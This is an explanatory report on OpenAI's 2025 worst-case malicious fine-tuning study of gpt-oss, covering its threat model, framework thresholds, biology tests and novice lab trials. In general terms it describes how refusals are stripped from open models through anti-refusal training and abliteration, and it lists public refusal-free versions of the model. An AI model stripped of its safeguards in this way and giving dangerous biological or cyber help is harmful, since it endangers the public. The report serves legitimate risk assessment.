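# OpenAI's 2025 worst-case malicious fine-tuning study of gpt-oss

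## What gpt-oss is and what OpenAI needed to find out

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models that anyone can download, run and retrain. Before the release, a team at the company tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make the larger one. The team trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a process OpenAI calls malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and compared them with other open and closed models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported that the copies scored lower overall than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had already judged to fall short of "High", the capability level at which it commits itself to special safeguards. They also concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could already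 do in biology, without advancing the frontier much.

### The models

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them has the model. Wallace and colleagues worked only with gpt-oss-120b, and "gpt-oss" without a number refers to that model.

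Both models handle only text. They are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they can search the web and run Python code. The larger one comes close to o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of the same year, on general benchmarks, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), released with the models. It also takes relatively little computing power for its size, because only about 5.1 billion of its parameters are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI compressed most of the weights enough for the whole model to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs as little as 16 gigabytes.

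OpenAI released the gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute them, including for profit. The models also come with a usage policy, but OpenAI has no technical means of enforcing it on a copy on someone else's computer.

### Why refusal rates are weak evidence for an open model

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse dangerous requests and filtered hazardous material, especially biosecurity knowledge, out of its pretraining data. A closed model has other protections besides refusals, because users reach it through the company's servers, where staff can watch for misuse, ban accounts and patch weaknesses. OpenAI loses those controls once it publishes the weights. It acknowledges in the model card that determined attackers could retrain the models to bypass refusals or to pursue harm directly, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access.

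Developers of earlier open models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this rate describes only the released version. In their own tests, the released gpt-oss scores roughly zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it always refuses, so the score doesn't measure how much the model knows.

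Removing refusals requires fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen body of material. A language model is first pre-trained, learning to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H100 chips. Fine-tuning starts from the trained model, so an attacker gets the expensive part of the training for free.

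The two common ways to fine-tune a model are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. In RL, the trainer supplies tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them. The model tries each task, often many times, and training adjusts its parameters to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Because nobody has to write out a correct answer in advance, RL suits tasks such as breaking into a practice computer system, where success is easy to check but the steps are hard to specify. OpenAI relied mainly on RL for this study, using the same training software that it uses for its own reasoning models.

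A developer can reward a model for refusing unsafe requests, and an attacker can use the same method to reward compliance. Wallace and colleagues call the attacker's use anti-refusal training and treat it separately from training that raises a model's skill in a dangerous field. Someone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary laboratory science or defensive security work may also accidentally improve its harmful abilities.

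### The Preparedness Framework and the meaning of "High"

To judge whether a retrained gpt-oss would be too dangerous to release, OpenAI used the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. This policy covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

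The policy covers three Tracked Categories, each with two capability levels, High and Critical. High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that a High model "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, with no ready precedent. The definition of High differs by category.

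| Tracked Category | What a model must do to count as High |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Make a meaningful difference, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to whether "novices" (people who have some basic training in a relevant technical field) can produce a biological or chemical threat that is already known |
| Cybersecurity | Remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
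| AI self-improvement | Have the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 |

The biology definition uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, so a model that reaches High stays there even if rival open models already offer the same help. High therefore measures absolute risk, the danger a model poses in itself, rather than marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. OpenAI looked at both for gpt-oss.

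The cybersecurity definition is looser. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman called the threshold vague and pointed out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers well before it automated their work. The objection is reasonable, though OpenAI's wording lists automation as only one way of removing bottlenecks. Even so, a model found to be "below High" in cybersecurity could still make a competent hacker a good deal faster.

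OpenAI commits itself not to deploy a model rated High in biology or cybersecurity until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of misuse. It lists three kinds of safeguard against malicious users: making the model withstand attempts to extract the capability, monitoring usage, and restricting access to trusted people. An open release weakens the first, because an attacker can train refusals away, and rules out the other two. OpenAI also requires strict security for High models, including tight limits on who can access them, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. In practice, a High finding would have come close to preventing the release of gpt-oss, which made testing the model beforehand so important.

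Test scores are only part of the evidence for the finding. OpenAI's automated tests have indicative thresholds, which are scores that the company sets in advance as signs that a model may have reached a given level. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), weighs the test scores with other evidence and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision. For gpt-oss, the SAG concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach High in either biology or cybersecurity.

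OpenAI did not attempt malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues explain that gpt-oss was not close to High in that category, and that a modest amount of further training was unlikely to change its ability to carry out long independent tasks by much. There is some evidence for the first reason, since OpenAI ran the unmodified model on three tests of software and research engineering and found it under the indicative thresholds. The second reason is an untested forecast, but a plausible one, since the model had already gone through extensive RL on a broad range of tasks before release.

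### The two questions

Wallace and colleagues asked two questions. The first was how capable gpt-oss is compared with existing models, and whether it advances the frontier in biology and cybersecurity. The second was how much its scores could rise with stronger elicitation, and how easily someone could apply that elicitation after the release. Elicitation means whatever brings out a model's full ability, including further training, better prompts, tools, and extra computing time.

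The paper reports measurements but does not aim to settle the risk level, the question that mattered most for the release. That level depends on threat models and safeguards as well as on scores. OpenAI gives its verdict in the model card, where it considers whether attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

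The answer was least certain for biology. In July 2025, weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in the biological and chemical category. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues considered all existing frontier models to be well below the High threshold.

Wallace and colleagues wanted to learn the ceiling for misuse, but the term "worst-case" in their paper's title needs qualification. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats any one-time attempt to elicit a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because elicitation techniques keep improving. As they do, OpenAI can retest a closed model and tighten its safeguards. It can also retest gpt-oss, but it cannot withdraw the model in response to the results.

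### An older promise

The idea of testing a model deliberately made more dangerous was already several years old. A reader named Daniel, commenting on a 2025 post by former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, recalled that his team had begun work on dangerous-capability testing in 2022. He had argued then that such tests would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of them. His colleagues agreed, he wrote, but settled for weaker methods in the meantime.

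OpenAI promised more in its written policy than its competitors did. In the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the policy, the company said it would evaluate base models and "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safety measures in place. It would do this before, during and after training, and whenever effective computing power more than doubled. The commitment covered both closed and open models.

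In the post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler praised OpenAI's commitment as the strongest in the industry but found little public evidence that the company was keeping it. Goldbach (2025) wrote that April that OpenAI had fine-tuned only an older, less capable model in this way and had never reported how newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini would score. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, responded that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said that there was no standard requirement to test fine-tuned versions and that it documented its practice openly.

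Within days, OpenAI dropped the commitment to test fine-tuned models in the second version of its framework. Adler wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by removing this requirement, though *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) also quotes him as happy overall to see the update.

The two texts largely support Adler's description. In the 2025 version, OpenAI still promises to test a variant that hardly ever refuses, with the best available software around it. Fine-tuning for a particular kind of misuse appears only in a parenthesis, as an example of how testing should match the access attackers will have: "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Adler's word "quietly" is also fair, because in the one change log entry on elicitation, out of twelve entries in all, OpenAI describes the new text as added detail and doesn't mention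 dropping a commitment. His description is too broad in one respect, since the parenthesis still includes fine-tuning for models whose weights will be released. gpt-oss is such a model, so the study fits the narrower policy and isn't a sign that OpenAI had returned to the broader one.

OpenAI first tried malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini, a closed model. METR, one of the study's outside reviewers, evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. It received an early draft with preliminary results from o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI then applied the procedure to gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account.

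### The documents and the version of the model they describe

Most of what outsiders know about the study comes from the paper and the model card. OpenAI put the paper on its website on 5 August 2025, the day it released gpt-oss, and the paper also circulated as a preprint that month. A later version, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, is in the 2026 programme of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The two abstracts are almost identical until the last sentence. In the 2025 version, the results "contributed to our decision to release the model", while in the conference version they led the researchers to believe that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The later claim needs stronger evidence because it is about how much harm the release adds, not just what influenced OpenAI's decision.

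Scores in the paper and the card differ slightly because Wallace and colleagues evaluated a near-final checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved shortly before training ended, while the card's figures are for the release version. They describe the two as similar in capability but warn that the numbers are not exactly comparable. That spring, a former technical employee had called testing such snapshots bad practice, and OpenAI had replied that they were nearly identical to the final models. The objection is weaker than usual for gpt-oss because the researchers then retrained the snapshot heavily, as an attacker would retrain the released weights, and their choices in that training probably matter more than any small difference at the starting point.

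## The attacker OpenAI assumed, and the removal of refusals

How dangerous gpt-oss can become depends partly on who retrains it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning, strong RL infrastructure and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can collect specialist data on a harmful subject. The attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as capable as gpt-oss from scratch, but can do extensive further training on a finished one.

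### The budget

Seven figures is a lot of money for fine-tuning. If an hour on one H100 chip rents for $2, a round number chosen for illustration, $1 million buys 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of the 2.1 million hours OpenAI spent training gpt-oss-120b. The whole original run would cost $4.2 million at that price, so an attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford the processor time for the final training run of a similar model. The bigger obstacles to building one are expertise, data and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run.

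The seven-figure sum is what the attacker could afford, not what OpenAI spent. In the model card, OpenAI describes the same attacker without a dollar figure. METR had asked the company to clarify how much computing power, skill and data it assumed for attackers with few resources. OpenAI responded that it had added clarifying language to the paper and would follow up on cost estimates. In the published threat model, however, Wallace and colleagues describe only the well-funded attacker. The omission matters because one of their two questions was how easily someone could apply stronger elicitation after the release. If most of the gains cost $20,000 instead of $2 million, far more people could obtain them.

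### OpenAI's training software as a stand-in

To estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do, Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's most effective internal RL methods and ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. Few outsiders are likely to have better training software. If OpenAI could not push the model to High with its own tools, an attacker with weaker ones would probably fail too. Infosecurity Magazine quoted Eric Wallace describing the aim as estimating "a rough 'upper bound' on the possible harms from adversaries".

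The inference works well for the training software, but an attacker's result also depends on the data and the training method. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and didn't fully cover the relevant skills. Someone with worse software but better data might get further than they did. They also say that additional pre-training, for instance on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, might add more than RL alone.

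gpt-oss also had less room to improve than the quality of the software might suggest, because OpenAI had already put it through extensive RL before release, using methods similar to those behind o3. So Wallace and colleagues expected targeted gains in the dangerous subjects and no dramatic change in general ability. However, an attacker has no deadline, and the same budget will buy more computing power as chips improve.

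### Two routes to a more dangerous model

Anti-refusal training gives access to what the model already knows, while training in a dangerous subject is meant to add ability. For the subject training, OpenAI trained one version of the model on biology data and web browsing, and the other on hacking puzzles.

Someone who makes a model more dangerous may not intend to misuse it. The added ability can be a by-product of legitimate scientific or security work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) also note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, in earlier research, benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe when released.

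### Anti-refusal training

The team first reversed the model's safety training with additional RL that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%. With only light adjustment of the training settings, the model also kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, mostly in science. OpenAI had already used this process on other recent models, including ChatGPT Agent.

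The result was no surprise, because earlier researchers had removed refusals from open models with supervised fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Some developers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several of these attempts in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They warned that such safeguards are very difficult even to test, and that the tests can easily make a defence look more durable than it is. OpenAI was therefore right to assume that an attacker would succeed at removing refusals.

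The anti-refusal version is the right baseline for the rest of the study because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. In the conference version of the paper, Wallace and colleagues report gpt-oss's scores on four biology tests before and after anti-refusal training. At this stage they had not added browsing or biology training.

| Test | Released behaviour (%) | Anti-refusal version (%) |
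|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long-form questions about creating biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on know-how that rarely appears in print | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding faults in unpublished laboratory procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| ProtocolQA: finding faults in published laboratory procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 |

On the first test, the model refused every question before OpenAI removed its refusals and scored 62.5% afterwards, without any new biology training. A developer who compared a biology-trained model with the released one would credit that whole rise to the biology training, although the model could already answer many of the questions. The other three tests use harmless questions that gpt-oss rarely refuses, so removing refusals could reveal little extra ability. The ProtocolQA score fell by about four of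 108 questions, too few to show that the training damaged the model. The original gpt-oss never refused on the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores there.

Some evidence from other models suggests that the choice of baseline matters more as models grow. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They found that the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions, which they call the "safety gap", widened with model size. Testing only the safeguarded version would therefore underestimate dangerous ability most in the largest models.

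Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing their approach would not help attackers enough to outweigh the value of openness, since they described the training only in general terms and kept the retrained weights private. That judgement looks sound at least for the removal of refusals, because other people had working versions of their own within days.

### An attacker far stronger than a novice

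The High capability level in biology concerns help to novices, but the assumed attacker has machine-learning expertise and perhaps millions of dollars. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in a footnote, saying that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of their datasets. They see this as a reason to treat their results as an upper bound on the extra risk from novices.

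That is reasonable if the novice has to do the training, but a skilled team could retrain gpt-oss and post the result online, where a novice would only need to know how to download and run it. In that case, the assumed attacker is less exaggerated than the footnote suggests. The main doubt is whether anyone with that much money and skill would use them to build a model for biological attacks and then give it away. Malicious groups would have good reasons to keep such a model secret, but a company that had trained it for ordinary research might publish it without much thought.

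The mismatch is smaller in cybersecurity, where Wallace and colleagues expect most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to expand their operations. These attackers already have technical staff, and a well-funded group could plausibly spend more than the threat model allows.

### The biology start-up

The threat model also sets an upper limit on the attacker's resources. An organisation that can build a model as good as gpt-oss gains little from downloading it, so leaving out the largest AI companies makes sense. It is harder to justify leaving out organisations that have more resources than the assumed attacker but would still find gpt-oss a useful starting point.

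OpenAI had not asked METR, which reviewed the study, to consider whether gpt-oss would pose risks in the hands of an actor who had more resources than the assumed attacker and raised the model's dangerous capabilities, deliberately or by accident. In a footnote to its review, METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining on gpt-oss and then releases the weights for others to use further. METR says this case would be out of scope.

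The example is awkward for the study because it combines two points that Wallace and colleagues make separately. They accept that legitimate training can increase dangerous ability, and they name limited data as a weakness of their own effort. A biology company might have years of laboratory records and staff scientists who could turn them into training material. Once it published the weights, a novice could use the model without those resources. It is not unusual for open models to develop this way. Casper and colleagues describe a supply chain in which models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, sometimes in several countries, which makes it hard to decide who is accountable for harm.

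OpenAI could reply that the start-up would be to blame for publishing the model. That may be fair, but the published model would be no less dangerous. A better reply is that the start-up could have used another open model. If that model would have served equally well, releasing gpt-oss adds little danger. This reply depends on how gpt-oss compares with other open models, and it addresses only marginal risk, not the absolute risk that High measures.

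The objection narrows the finding to what OpenAI could achieve with its own methods and a limited collection of data, as a stand-in for one well-funded attacker. OpenAI did not test what a series of companies and hobbyists might do with gpt-oss over several years, each starting from the last one's published weights. The objection does not show that a start-up could push gpt-oss to High, and METR did not claim that one could.

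### Public versions without refusals

People began sharing refusal-free versions of gpt-oss almost immediately. PromptLayer's catalogue entry *OpenAi-GPT-oss-20b-abliterated-uncensored-NEO-Imatrix-gguf* lists one version of the smaller model with 52,000 downloads and a creation date of 7 August 2025, two days after OpenAI's release. Its maker started from another refusal-free version, so someone else had probably removed the refusals sooner. Ollama, a service for running models on one's own computer, carries refusal-free versions of both sizes, which had been downloaded 139,400 times by June 2026. These figures count downloads, not people, and most users may have had harmless reasons. The original models are also downloaded far more often. Casper and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b alone at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

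The makers of these versions used abliteration, which edits a model's weights to delete the internal signal associated with refusing. The versions' popularity doesn't show whether they still work well. The clearest published measurement for gpt-oss comes from a different project, *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025), which released refusal-free versions of ten open models, including gpt-oss-20b, in the same month as OpenAI's release. On 100 requests for harmful help, the original gpt-oss-20b refused 99% and the Jinx version refused 2%. *Jinx* reports only "minor degradation of general ability" across the ten models.

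Their result supports OpenAI's finding that refusals can be removed without much loss elsewhere, but it is rough evidence. They ran the original model four times on each question and their own version only once, because the usual software did not yet support their version. They also worked only with the smaller gpt-oss model, so OpenAI's own measurements remain the better evidence for the larger one.

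Zhao and Dong also cited OpenAI's gpt-oss documentation to argue that current open models were not yet capable enough to pose significant risks, and concluded that their versions were safe enough to publish. This goes further than OpenAI did. OpenAI judged that retrained versions of one model fell below High, a threshold tied to mass casualties and enormous economic losses. A model well below that threshold can still help someone commit fraud or write malicious software, and Zhao and Dong's own examples include both.

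Later work on other model families suggests that abliteration usually reduces general ability only slightly. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) covers 42 modified models from families such as Qwen and Gemma. Their average change in capability ranged from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Models whose word-by-word predictions had shifted further from the original tended to lose more. These results don't directly test gpt-oss, but they make OpenAI's GPQA result easier to believe.

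A model can keep the same test scores and still change in other ways. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compares one Gemma and one Qwen model with versions modified by huihui-ai, the maker of the gpt-oss versions on Ollama. The test used 10,800 decisions that the original models never refused to make, so any difference had to be a side effect of removing refusals. The modified models made measurably different decisions. The modified Gemma also became less confident in its answers, while the modified Qwen became more confident.

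OpenAI removed refusals with RL rather than abliteration, which may have caused different or fewer side effects. Still, its anti-refusal version probably differs from the released gpt-oss in more than its refusals. This matters little for a jump from zero to 62.5%, but it is a reason to be cautious about gains of one or two points over the baseline, which could come from an accidental change in how the model answers as easily as from new knowledge of biology.

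## What the biology tests measure and how experts score on them

Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's scores on the four main biology tests to those of scientists with doctorates. All four are written tests with no lab work. The model reads a question, may search the web, and writes or selects an answer.

| Test | Format and size | Grader | Expert scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers; number of questions not stated | A language model (o1-preview) with a rubric | About 20% |
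| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Multiple choice; number of questions not stated | Answer key | Consensus 80%; 80th percentile 63% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 short-answer questions | A language model (GPT-4o) | 54% (80th percentile in the paper, consensus in the model card); median 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 52 short-answer questions, one for each of 52 protocols | Not stated | 80th percentile 36.4% |

### Questions about biological threats

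Gryphon Free Response is the biology test most directly about harm. Its questions cover five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. OpenAI wrote them with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security. A version of o1-preview without safety measures marks the answers using a detailed rubric for each question. OpenAI compared the model's marks with a biosecurity expert's and adjusted the rubric and the grader where the marks differed.

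The expert score of 20% is approximate, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure. The anti-refusal version of gpt-oss scored 62.5%, but that doesn't mean it knows three times as much as an expert. A detailed rubric tends to favour long, thorough answers, which a language model can write in seconds.

Biorisk Tacit Knowledge, also made with Gryphon, covers the same five stages. To answer some of its questions about unwritten know-how, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. For others, only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answer. OpenAI has never published the questions, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

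About four in five experts scored 63% or lower on this test. The experts' consensus score was 80%, which OpenAI calculated by taking their most common answer to each question and marking those answers as if one person had given them. Pooling answers this way removes many individual mistakes. For example, if five people each have an independent 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 68% of the time.

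Every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the single-expert score of 63%, but none beat the panel's 80%. The lower score is the better baseline for judging misuse, since a novice would have trouble finding even one expert to help, let alone a panel. The models' success also raises some doubt about how tacit the knowledge is. They may have found the answers in published sources or worked them out by eliminating less plausible options.

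### Finding faults in laboratory procedures

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed. Each ProtocolQA question presents a commonly used published protocol (a written, step-by-step laboratory procedure) with a serious error added, and describes the result. The model must say how to fix the procedure. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote the original questions as multiple choice, and OpenAI turned 108 of them into short-answer questions, which are harder because the model has no list to choose from. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test for comparison.

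Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% as the 80th-percentile expert score, while the model card describes it as the consensus score. The paper's description is more plausible, because it is hard to count the "most common answer" when people write their own, and an 80th percentile of 54% fits well with a median of 42%. If the paper is right, a model scoring 54% would match a strong individual scientist rather than the pooled judgement of a group. The discrepancy does not affect the result for gpt-oss, because every model in the card also scored below the median.

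Another weakness of ProtocolQA is that a model may have read the original protocols during training. For TroubleshootingBench, Wallace and colleagues therefore asked scientists to write out protocols that they had used in the laboratory and that were not available online. The scientists had doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering. If they started from a published protocol, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, each describing a mistake in carrying it out and the failed result.

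The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. Other experts checked them, and OpenAI kept the best 52, which had 156 questions in total. Twelve independent experts answered one question per protocol, and the models answered the same 52 questions.

Unpublished protocols matter because a model could answer questions about a published one from memory. For example, students extract DNA from strawberries by mashing the fruit with salty, soapy water, straining it, and pouring ice-cold alcohol on top, which makes the DNA gather in white strands. An invented question in the style of ProtocolQA might replace the alcohol with cold water and report that no strands appeared. A model trained on many copies of the usual instructions could spot the changed word without understanding that DNA dissolves in water and clumps together in alcohol.

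Now suppose a teacher has an unpublished version in which students crush the fruit gently by hand. One student instead uses a blender at full speed for five minutes and gets a cloudy liquid with no long strands, probably because the blades broke the DNA into short pieces. The model can't compare this with a familiar text, so it has to infer the cause from how rough handling affects DNA. TroubleshootingBench focuses on physical details like how to break up tissue.

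The 80th-percentile expert scored only 36.4%. The questions may be hard, but an experiment can also fail for several plausible reasons, and the answer key may include only the one its writer had in mind. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. For *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark that includes a successor to ProtocolQA, question writers had to choose errors that would cause an unambiguous failure, and they could submit unpublished protocols as well as public ones.

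The 36.4% threshold is also imprecise. If the 52 questions were a random sample of all possible questions, a score at that level would have a standard error of √(0.364 × 0.636 / 52), or about 6.7 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way. Comparisons between models and experts are somewhat more precise than this because both answered the same questions. But with only 12 experts, the threshold depends on the results of one or two people.

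### Four tests from SecureBio

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, to run four of its tests on gpt-oss. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The full version has 322 questions and includes images. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, Wallace and colleagues gave every model 101 questions that could be answered from text alone.

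The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions on methods that any molecular biology laboratory would need. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. Like the VCT, both tests require a model to select every correct answer from a list. World-class Biology (WCB) has 70 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a few specialists have, and answers are marked against a rubric.

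Human experts averaged 22% on the original VCT, but that score is a poor baseline for the text-only subset, which may be easier or harder. The model card reports results from an older 350-question version, on which humans averaged 40%. This large difference between versions is a good reason not to treat any expert score as a fixed measure of human ability.

In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT. On WCB it outscored everyone except one person, who had answered only two questions. The tests were still useful for comparing gpt-oss with competing models in 2025, but they can no longer show that a leading model knows less than specialists do.

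### Keeping the answers out of web searches

Models that can browse the web could look up an answer instead of working it out. For ProtocolQA and the older virology test, OpenAI blocked certain websites from the models' search results. The sites blocked for ProtocolQA included a popular one where scientists share protocols. An automated classifier also checked the browsing records for signs of cheating, and staff reviewed every case it flagged.

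If the blocking missed a copy of an answer, the model's score would be too high. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, so it would not weaken a finding that the model fell below High. Blocking can also make the score too low, because a real attacker could visit the blocked sites. But with those sites open, ProtocolQA would mostly measure how well a model can search, and anyone following a published protocol can find a copying mistake without AI by checking the original.

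### Written answers and laboratory skill

Someone could answer all these questions correctly and still ruin an experiment. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentorship and that delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and the senses. A written test cannot measure these skills. Most of the tests also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, so their relevance depends on how closely the stand-ins resemble that work.

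Wallace and colleagues chose tests of "key bottleneck steps", the points where an attempt is likely to get stuck. A model that cannot find a fault when it has the whole protocol and a clear description of the result will probably struggle to help a novice who describes the problem badly or fails to notice it. High scores are harder to interpret than low ones, because the novice might be unable to carry out good advice.

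But scoring below experts is less reassuring than it looks, because the High level concerns novices and OpenAI reports no novice scores on these tests. A model that finds one fault in four may do worse than a scientist but better than a beginner working alone. However, a beginner using the model would also get three wrong answers for every right one, with little idea which to trust.

Some biosecurity researchers think people overestimate manual skill as a barrier. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If this is right, good written advice could take a novice further than Olvera's argument suggests. Researchers have begun to test this by putting novices in real laboratories.

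### What happened when novices used AI in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran a small pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five had only the internet. They had to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria so that the bacteria would produce proinsulin, a harmless protein. The task took about three days, and everyone had two attempts.

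Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. A difference of one person means very little, and the researchers had also helped participants who got stuck. During preparations for the study, people using a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio kept getting instructions to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. This didn't seem to happen with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

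A much larger trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other 77 also had the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

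The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

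Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be chance (P = 0.759). AI appeared to help more with cell culture, where 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was larger and statistically significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who dropped out. The share of people who reached each intermediate step was also higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

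After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

The trial was too small to narrow this down, because the tasks proved much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have swung the main result. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate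 one.

Some of the laboratory findings support the argument about manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn techniques by watching them. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI also became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

There were obstacles besides manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague reexamined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, focusing on the DNA assembly task. Participants in this task had to choose the right DNA fragments from a collection before joining them. Choosing fragments requires no manual skill, and the AI models often gave wrong advice about it.

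Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and method that could have worked. Since 12 people produced the correct DNA, the success rate for the manual part was up to 41%, rather than the 21% that had made laboratory skill look like the main problem. Those 29 may also have been more careful than the others, who might not have done as well even with good advice.

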